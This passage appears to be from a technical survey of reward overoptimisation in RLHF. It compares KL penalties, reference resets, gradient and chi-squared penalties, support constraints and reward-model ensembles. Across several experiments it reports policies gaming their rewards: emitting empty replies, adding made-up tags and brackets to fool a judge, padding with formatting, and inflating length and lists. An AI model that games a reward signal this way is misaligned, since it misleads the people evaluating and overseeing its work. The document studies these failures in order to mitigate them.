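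With a total KL budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones. With 20 nats, they were more frequent in the longer conversations, even though the divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is small, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

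The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can redirect an imitator into a simple, unhumanlike pattern with little KL divergence. But the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, which is not why silence was simple. The reward was also far cruder than a modern reward model. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability any plausible explanation assigns it, and asks for help when too little probability remains. They could not test it because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

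### Does a more conservative start help?

Developers sometimes train a policy on fixed preference data, then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, contrary to intuition, a stronger penalty in the first stage makes the second stage less safe.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model using DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.0 or 2.38. They then trained each resulting policy on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward. To measure reward hacking, they scaled the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then added up the amount by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy during training. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

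The evidence is weak because it comes from only three settings, with no repeated runs reported. The penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage. The measure counts only the moments when the difference between scaled proxy and true reward was positive, but the difference was negative for most of training. In the run with the lowest β, the difference swung as low as −3 million, which suggests that the scaling was unstable.

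The mechanism Sahoo and colleagues propose also has problems. They argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and so easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But before the second stage, the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix also shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. A conservative first stage may still be able to backfire, but this experiment does not show that it can.

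### Why many reasoning models drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves out the KL term. Its stated reason is that RLHF tries to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the original model, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from it. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training makes it succeed every time, the KL divergence on that problem must be at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and changes in how the model reasons can add much more.

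The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The published breakdown attributes this gain to other changes and does not list removing the penalty separately, so the gain is not evidence that removing the penalty improves results.

DAPO also avoids learned reward models, because policies tend to exploit them. Instead, a rule gives 1 point if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. The developers rewrote the problems so that every answer is an integer, which reduces mistakes in reading the answers. Like other rule-based checks, this rule has no training distribution for the policy to leave, and it cannot give an extreme score. The main reason for a KL penalty in RLHF is therefore largely absent, so success without one on these tasks is little evidence that the penalty can be safely dropped when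 the reward is a learned model.

The penalty has other uses, though. Without it (β = 0), the objective does not refer to the original model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Korbak and colleagues argued that the penalty also preserves variety. With a positive β, the optimal policy keeps the original model's relative probabilities for correct responses.

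Reinforcement learning may itself provide some of this protection. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, cites research in which training on a model's own samples tended to find solutions close to the original model, even without a penalty. In that research, divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

Dropping the penalty can also make training collapse. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small models to answer questions about distances, directions and object counts in videos. The reward came from rules, as in DAPO, but training collapsed easily at β = 0. Setting β to 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that value, even a KL divergence of 100 nats would reduce the reward by only 0.01 points, so the penalty probably stabilised training without meaningfully limiting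 how far the policy moved. It did not stop reward hacking. When the researchers rewarded longer responses to encourage real observation of the video, some responses just added empty formatting tags.

In 2026, training recipes have moved further from using a fixed reference policy, at least for models that use tools. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 have no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version sets β to zero. GLM-5 also uses learned reward models for some tasks, but Lambert describes removing the penalty in the context of tool-using agents, so its removal is weaker evidence about training with learned reward models.

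These developers still restrain the policy, but relative to the model that generated the training text. The software that generates an agent's responses can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it, and a task may take more than 20 turns. In TMax, instability grew once tasks took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5. Newer algorithms therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the policy being trained and the one that generated them. Like PPO's clipping, this keeps each update reliable but doesn't limit how far the policy moves overall.

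## Moving or replacing the fixed reference policy

With a fixed reference policy, a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimisation but also holds back real improvement. Some researchers have tried to avoid this tradeoff by moving the reference during training, and others by restraining the policy with something other than KL divergence.

### Resetting the reference

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy. This resets the KL divergence to zero, and training continues with the same penalty. The idea drew attention through ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a regularly updated survey, ordinary training on such tasks stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence eventually dominates the objective.

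NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The first run ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. The developers then reset the reference policy and the optimiser's internal state, kept the other settings, and the scores rose again. Most later resets coincided with other changes, such as new data or more responses per prompt, so their effect is harder to isolate.

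It is a little surprising that the penalty could dominate, because NVIDIA set β to only 0.0001. The reason may be that the penalty used k3 in the loss. If the reference policy assigns a sampled token 10,000 times the probability that the current policy does, k3 is about 10,000, so the penalty for that token is about 1 even at this β.

NVIDIA's rewards came from programs that check answers, so resetting the reference policy only had to let the trained policy move further from its starting point. With a learned reward model, moving further also risks taking the policy outside the distribution the reward model was trained on, where its scores are less reliable.

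### The same ideal optimum, but different results

Suppose that each round of training between resets reaches its exact optimum. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and normalises them. The second does the same to the result of the first, and so on. After i rounds,

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(i × r(y)/β)

which is the optimum for a single round with the original reference policy and a penalty of β/i. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and an overrated bad response, five rounds at β = 5 would therefore end at the optimum for β = 1, where the average true value is −0.61. In the fifth round the policy moves only 0.09 nats from its latest reference, but it ends 1.55 nats from the original one. Resets put no lasting limit on how far a policy can go.

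Resets can still help in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch, Ishida and Sugiyama, tested them on summarizing Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The researchers trained policies with GRPO, usually reset the reference every 200 steps, and tuned β separately for each method. The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's own summaries.

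| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably and made no real difference to the fourth. A smaller fixed β did not match them. One comparison used β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without, so that the two ideal optima coincide after five rounds. After 1,200 steps the proxy scores were similar, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i did better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

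The difference must therefore come from how training proceeds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that basic policy-gradient training can make the best response exponentially rarer even while the average reward rises. This can happen when common, fairly good responses gain probability faster than a rarer best one. The policy then hardly ever produces the best response, so training can rarely reinforce it and stalls. A weak penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this, because its effect becomes strong only after most of the decline has happened.

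Resets allow a strong penalty, which makes each round a smaller and easier problem. If every round reaches its optimum, the shortfall from the highest possible average reward after t rounds is at most β × log(c)/t, where c is the average number of attempts the original model needs to produce a best response. With c = 6 and β = 1, the shortfall after ten rounds is at most 0.18. But the theory assumes the reward is correct. If the reward model is faulty, the theory shows only that resets help the policy reach a high proxy score, and in the summarisation runs the proxy scores were about equal.

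The form of the penalty may be another reason. Ackermann and colleagues put it in the loss, where GRPO implementations usually use k3 and so penalise the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. For that divergence, i rounds at β do not have the same optimum as one round at β/i. Repeating the experiment with k1 in the reward would show how much this matters.

### Sharp maxima and the gradient penalty

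Ackermann and colleagues base their own explanation on what happened within each round. Just after a reset, the proxy score rose quickly and the policy gradient was large. Once the score levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. The next round began with a more accurate reward model. Longer rounds generally gave better policies but needed many more steps.

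They argue that the policy had settled on a flat maximum, where small changes to its weights hardly change the score. At a sharp maximum, small changes lower the score a lot. Their argument that flat maxima go with accurate scores has three steps:

1. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flat maxima.
2. If the score is insensitive to small changes in the weights, it is also insensitive to small changes in the response.
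3. True quality changes gradually between similar responses, so if two similar responses have very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong.

The third step gives a lower bound on the reward model's loss. If two similar responses differ in true quality by at most 0.5, annotators following the Bradley-Terry model would prefer each one between 38% and 62% of the time. If the reward model scores them more than 3 apart, it gives one of them a more than 95% chance of being preferred. The predicted and actual probabilities then differ by at least 0.33, and the extra loss on the pair is at least twice the square of this gap, or 0.22. If a tenth of the policy's pairs are like this, the average loss is at least 0.022 higher than it would be with perfect scores.

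Instead of relying on resets to find flat maxima, the researchers then penalised the squared length of the gradient directly, with a coefficient γ. An exact calculation would need second derivatives for all the policy's weights, so they estimated it from two ordinary gradients. The training code computes the gradient g of the loss, temporarily moves the weights by ε × g, and computes a second gradient g′ on the same responses. It then restores the weights and updates them with

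g + γ × (g′ − g)/ε

The fraction approximates the gradient of half the squared length of g, so subtracting it makes the gradient shorter. Reusing the old responses worked well with ε = 0.001 and avoided generating new ones. In mathematics runs on eight GPUs, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, while the gradient penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the finished policies against reference answers. The policies were Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes.

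| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets with KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty without KL | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every model size, but its lead was clear only at 3 billion parameters. Resets lost much of the advantage they had on summaries. The team repeated the whole pipeline, including reward model training, twice more at 1.5 billion parameters. The gradient penalty did best with the two weaker reward models, while resets did slightly better than it with the strongest.

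Another experiment replaced the reward model with a language-model judge. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved school mathematics problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, given the correct answers, scored its work from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to add brackets and made-up tags that wrongly raised its scores. Its accuracy ended at 20.7%, compared with 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with the gradient penalty. When the policy was as large as the judge, the accuracies were 1.9%, 55.5% and 67.8%, respectively. The team did not tune the penalties for these runs, so the comparison with KL is less fair than the one on AlpacaFarm.

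In the unpenalised runs, the gradient grew as the judge's scores diverged from actual accuracy, which suggests that developers could monitor the gradient as a warning sign. But a small gradient could mislead them, because a policy that always writes the same response has a gradient of zero, no matter how bad that response is. In the stalled training that Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe, the gradient is also tiny while the policy is poor.

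The theory also covers only part of the problem. The proof needs a measure of distance between responses and assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, while language models choose discrete tokens. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so true quality may not change gradually. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the reward model may have flat maxima that are wrong, in which case the penalty could encourage reward hacking. They did not see this happen, but a reward model's errors could build up gradually. In the earlier length example, adding ten words never raised the score by more than 0.125, yet the reward model overrated an 800-word answer by more than 10 points.

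### Measuring distance by chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average of the probability ratio q(y)/p(y) over the policy's responses, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so very large ratios increase χ² far more than they increase KL divergence. The table compares the two when a policy makes one response more common and scales down the rest proportionally.

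| Reference probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.60 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |

Making the rare response 100 times rarer adds less than half a nat to the KL divergence but multiplies χ² by 100. If the reference policy also generated the reward model's training responses, χ² equals C² − 1, where C is the coverage coefficient from Tang and colleagues' bound.

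Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a χ² penalty from the correlation ρ between proxy and true scores on the reference policy's responses. Shift and scale both scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on those responses. The proxy score is then ρ times the true score plus an error with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²), so

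gain in true score ≥ (gain in proxy score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the subtracted term is 1.2, so if the proxy score has risen by 1.8 standard deviations, true quality has risen by at least 0.75. The KL bound requires light tails, but this bound requires only finite variances. It also suggests how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, notes that the policy should stay closer to the reference when the correlation is weaker. A developer would still have to estimate ρ from samples, which can miss rare, large errors.

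With a penalty of λ × χ² instead of a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by 1 + (score − average score)/(2λ), as long as no result is negative. The multiplier therefore grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially. In the three-response example with λ = 0.22, the policy writes the good response 89% of the time, the bad one 11% and the dull one never. Its average true value is 0.66, compared with at most 0.38 under any KL penalty. This policy is about 1 nat from the reference, much further than the best KL-penalised one.

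Measured gains have been smaller. In a gold-model RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues found a median true reward of 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL result varied by 0.27 between seeds, so the 0.13 difference between the two penalties is not convincing. They also chose each method's coefficient using true reward, which developers usually can't measure.

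Changing what the penalty compares made more difference in tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues compared how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, a distribution called the occupancy measure. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its individual choices but left patients with very different blood sugar. The researchers estimated the occupancy divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. A χ² penalty on occupancy gave a true reward of −47.6 thousand, against −74.8 thousand for a χ² penalty on individual choices and −72.6 thousand for the starting policy. A KL penalty on occupancy did almost as well, at −48.9 thousand, so most of the benefit came from comparing occupancy. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that answers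 a single prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies a χ² penalty to training on preferences without a separate reward model. Its method, χPO, adds the probability ratio itself to the logarithm of that ratio in DPO's score, which corresponds to penalising χ² and KL divergence together. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with about exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

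In the paper's example of the danger, the reference policy writes a response of quality 0.5 half the time and a worthless one once in 2n attempts, where n is the number of comparisons. The data may well not include the worthless response, so its learned reward could wrongly be 1. With n = 10,000, the optimal DPO policy writes the worthless response 1.5% of the time at β = 0.1 but 69% of the time at β = 0.05. Under χPO, the corresponding shares are at most about 0.1% and 0.2%. A well-chosen β would therefore let DPO avoid this problem in the simple case, so the paper uses a more elaborate example to show that sometimes no β does. In practice, χ² is attractive because a slightly wrong coefficient does less harm. However, χ², like Rényi divergence, is hard to estimate from samples.

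### Staying within the reward model's data

All these penalties measure distance from a policy, but the reward model is accurate near its training data, which may cover a wider range of responses than that policy usually produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts the policy to responses similar to those in the training data and lets it move freely within those limits.

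Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts which tokens could come next in its training responses. During reinforcement learning, a value network estimates the future reward after each token. The method replaces this estimate with the lowest possible value for any token that the training data do not support. Estimates for supported tokens stay the same, as long as the policy then writes only supported tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, changes the reward for familiar responses too. Dai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that writes only supported tokens.

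To check that support is a useful signal, they collected responses from throughout RLHF training and paired them with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% when the responses contained unsupported tokens. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between early and late responses.

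The formal rule excludes a token only if its probability is exactly zero, but a language model gives every token some probability. Any implementation therefore needs a cut-off and depends on a learned prediction that can be wrong on unfamiliar text. The approach also addresses only errors from extrapolation. If the comparisons had included the overrated bad response from the three-response example and the reward model had still misjudged it, the rule would not change its score, and a policy free to move within the supported region would write that response every time.

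### Capping the score

Another approach is to cap the proxy score instead of the policy's distance from the reference. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed Constrained PPO for training with one or more reward models. As Dai and colleagues describe it, each reward model has a threshold beyond which its score stops being useful, and the method minimises KL divergence while keeping the policy from exceeding these thresholds. Finding the thresholds beforehand requires an independent measure of quality.

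With a single reward model and a limit on the average score, this resembles choosing β well, because the policy with the smallest KL divergence for any given average score is the optimal KL-penalised policy for some β. In the three-response example, a limit of 0.54 would stop the policy at the highest true value it can reach under a KL penalty, which is only 0.38.

Capping each response's score at 1 would instead make the good and bad responses tie. With a very small KL penalty, the policy would write them in their original proportion of 39 to 1, for an average true value of 0.93. But this works so well only because the cap equals the good response's true quality. A cap of 3 would leave the bad response with the highest score, and the policy would write it almost every time.

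## Reward-model ensembles

Most of the penalties described so far discourage a policy from leaving its reference even when the reward model scores the new responses correctly. An ensemble is an attempt to estimate where the reward model is wrong. Developers train several reward models for the same task, score every response with all of them, and combine the scores into one reward. Lowering the combined score when the individual scores differ, which researchers call pessimism, reduces what the policy gains from responses that only some members overrate.

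### Why members agree on familiar responses

Every member of the ensemble is trained on the same comparisons, so the members score responses like those in the data similarly. The comparisons do little to constrain the scores of very different responses, so those scores depend more on random factors such as each member's starting weights.

Suppose developers fit five versions of the straight-line reward model for answer length, each to a small set of comparisons between answers of 100 to 200 words. Chance makes the slopes vary around 1.25 points per 100 words with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the lines cross at 150 words. Their scores then have a standard deviation of 0.05 for a 200-word answer and 0.65 for an 800-word answer, so disagreement gives some warning that the longer answer is unfamiliar. But all five lines still overrate that answer by about 10 points, and disagreement doesn't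 reveal this shared error because it measures only how much the scores depend on chance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured disagreement among real reward models at Google. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned each version five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models per size. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

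The models' scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the chosen summary 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a single draw. Models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Changing the pretraining seed therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports a similar effect, with ensemble variance averaging 0.0051 on comparisons from reference policies and 0.0139 on comparisons from trained ones.

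### Making the members differ

The way to build an ensemble that takes the least compute is to change the random seed for fine-tuning. The seed sets the starting weights of the reward model's output layer and the order of the training data. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs. The median variance of their scores for the better response ranged from 3.81 on chat to 5.14 on safety. Part of this variance is harmless, because one model may score everything higher than another. But the models also differed in the score gap between the better and worse responses, although much less on reasoning questions.

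Developers can also vary the training data between ensemble members. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) did this by counting each comparison either twice or not at all for each member, with equal probability, so that every member trained on a different half of the data. To test whether disagreement predicted error, Gleave and Irving needed correct answers to compare against, so they trained one model on a large set of human judgements about summaries and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities.

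Disagreement between ensemble members only weakly predicted the size of the error. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which accounts for 13% of the variation. Resampling the data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the problem was with the disagreement itself. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They mainly wanted to use disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, but a pessimistic reward relies on it too. However, none of their summaries came from a policy trained against the ensemble, and disagreement may predict error better on more unusual text.

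The results from Google support their suspicion about pretraining. Two 3-billion-parameter reward models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases, compared with 40% for models from different runs. But pretraining each ensemble member separately is very expensive. Public models from different developers are cheaper and also add variety, and teams that retrain the reward model during training can combine the versions from successive rounds.

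### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- the mean of the members' scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score from any member
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared difference from the mean and λ sets the strength of the penalty

Suppose five members score three responses, and λ is 0.5.

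| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 4.5, 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

Ranking by the mean puts B above A, because B's three high scores outweigh its two low ones. Ranking by the minimum puts A first. The variance penalty also puts A first if λ is above about 0.14, since a smaller penalty does not cancel B's half-point lead in the mean.

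Now suppose that C is worthless and that its high scores come from an error all five members share, such as overrating a particular format. Every rule still ranks C first by a wide margin, because its scores look the same as those of an excellent response.

The minimum and the variance also need the members to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. If the first member scored every response 10 points lower, the mean would still rank the responses in the same order. But the minimum would always be that member's score, so the ensemble would amount to a single reward model. The variance would rise to 16.0 for A and 13.5 for B, and both pessimistic rules would now prefer B. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding to the reward model's loss a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

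### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who assigns a weight to each of the k members and wants the weighted average score to be as low as possible. The weights must add up to 1, and the opponent pays β for every nat of KL divergence between them and equal weights of 1/k. With scores rᵢ and weights wᵢ, the opponent minimises

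sum of wᵢ × rᵢ + β × sum of wᵢ × log(k × wᵢ)

The algebra that gave the optimal KL-penalised policy also solves this problem, with equal weights in place of the reference policy and the sign of the score reversed. The opponent's best weights are proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β), and the lowest possible total is −β × log S, where S is the mean of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the members. This total becomes the ensemble's score:

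combined score = −β × log(mean of exp(−score/β))

For response B at β = 1, the opponent puts 96% of the weight on the two lowest-scoring members, and the combined score is 1.10, compared with 1.99 for response A.

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent's weights nearly equal, so the combined score is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the combined score approaches that minimum. It exceeds the minimum by at most β × log k, because S is at least exp(−lowest score/β)/k.

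The variance penalty comes from stopping a series early. For large β, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β + r²/(2β²). Averaging this over the members, taking the logarithm and dropping the smaller terms gives

log S ≈ −mean/β + variance/(2β²)

The combined score is then approximately mean − variance/(2β), which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). The approximation is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. The table compares the combined score with the approximation for response B, whose scores fall into a high group and a low group.

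| β | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −15.00 |

The full formula always stays between the minimum and the mean. The approximation can fall far below the lowest member's score, which no weighted average of the members' scores could do. Hahami and colleagues point this out but still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members. The full formula still looks safer for small β.

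Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β to the policy's KL coefficient, which would remove λ as a separate setting, though they say the two coefficients need not be equal. At the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used with PPO, this would make λ equal to 50, while the experiments used values such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so their default is best treated as a hypothesis.

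The derivation also shows that pessimism is an assumption. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty treats exp(score/β) as evidence. Averaging that evidence over the members gives β × log(mean of exp(score/β)), which is never below the members' mean score. At β = 1, response B would then score 3.59, so uncertainty would raise its score. Pessimism is justified by the expectation that training will push the policy toward the reward model's mistakes.

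### Tests against a gold model

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model 7 billion. Each ensemble usually had five members, trained on the same comparisons with different seeds. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

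The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. At 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models had a gold score up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy labels. Combining the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum, or by taking the mean with a variance penalty, showed no overoptimisation with either kind of label. Taking the mean alone led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

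The percentages compare scores at the end of a fixed budget, so a developer who stopped each single-model run at its peak would have seen a smaller gain. The percentages also depend on where the reward scale's zero is set. The shapes of the curves are better evidence, and they support the pessimistic rules.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, 0.2, which held back improvement considerably.

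Measurements during PPO support the proposed mechanism, in which the policy moves towards responses that some members overrate unless the reward discourages it. When the policy maximised the ensemble's mean reward, the variance among members rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With a variance penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%.

Ensembles of four or five members did better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five. The advantage over single models persisted with larger reward models and more data. But all of these experiments used one gold model, so they did not include human error.

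### Tests with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for summarisation and helpful dialogue on human comparisons and reached a more cautious conclusion. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-64 sampling, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the supervised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. For dialogue, with best-of-32 sampling, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

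These figures are for the mean, which was usually the best rule or close to it. For the pretraining ensemble on summaries, the minimum reached 88.3%. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries. These results probably differ from Coste and colleagues' partly because best-of-64 reaches only about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, so it was less likely to find responses that a few members greatly overrated.

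In reinforcement learning, the benefit depended on the size of the reward models. The table gives the judge's average score for summaries when the policy maximised the mean.

| Parameters per reward model | KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
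| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

At 770 million parameters, weakening the KL penalty lowered the judge's score for the single model and for the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, but raised it for the pretraining ensemble. At 220 million parameters, weakening it lowered all three scores. At 3 billion, both kinds of ensemble were much better than a single model, and at equal KL coefficients it hardly mattered whether the ensemble's members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning seed.

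The judge had been trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to compare responses. Its comparisons also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge had. Evidently, a judge trained on the same data as the reward models can make a remedy look better than it is.

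### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the policies' writing that ensembles had failed to prevent. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy on news articles wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

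These changes occurred even with different pretraining seeds. In the Reddit data, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. All the reward models learned these preferences, and training amplified them far beyond anything in the data. Response C in the example above shows the same failure on a small scale.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no rule for combining scores can correct an error shared by all members from the scores alone. Each score is the response's true quality plus that member's error. If true quality were 3 points lower and every error 3 points higher, the scores would be the same, and so would any function of them, including their variance. Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

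They also give a formula for how much averaging helps. If each member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is

σ² × (1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ)

The ensemble is therefore equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) members with independent errors. In an experiment with four judges, this came to about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. In the earlier example where quality and error had equal variances, four independent reward models raised the ratio s from 0.5 to 0.8. Four models equivalent to 1.5 independent ones would raise it only to 0.6.

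The figure of 1.5 may be too low because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. A pessimistic penalty based on the variance among the members' scores is weakest when the members are most likely to be wrong together, because the expected variance, σ² × (1 − 1/k) × (1 − ρ), falls as their errors become more correlated.

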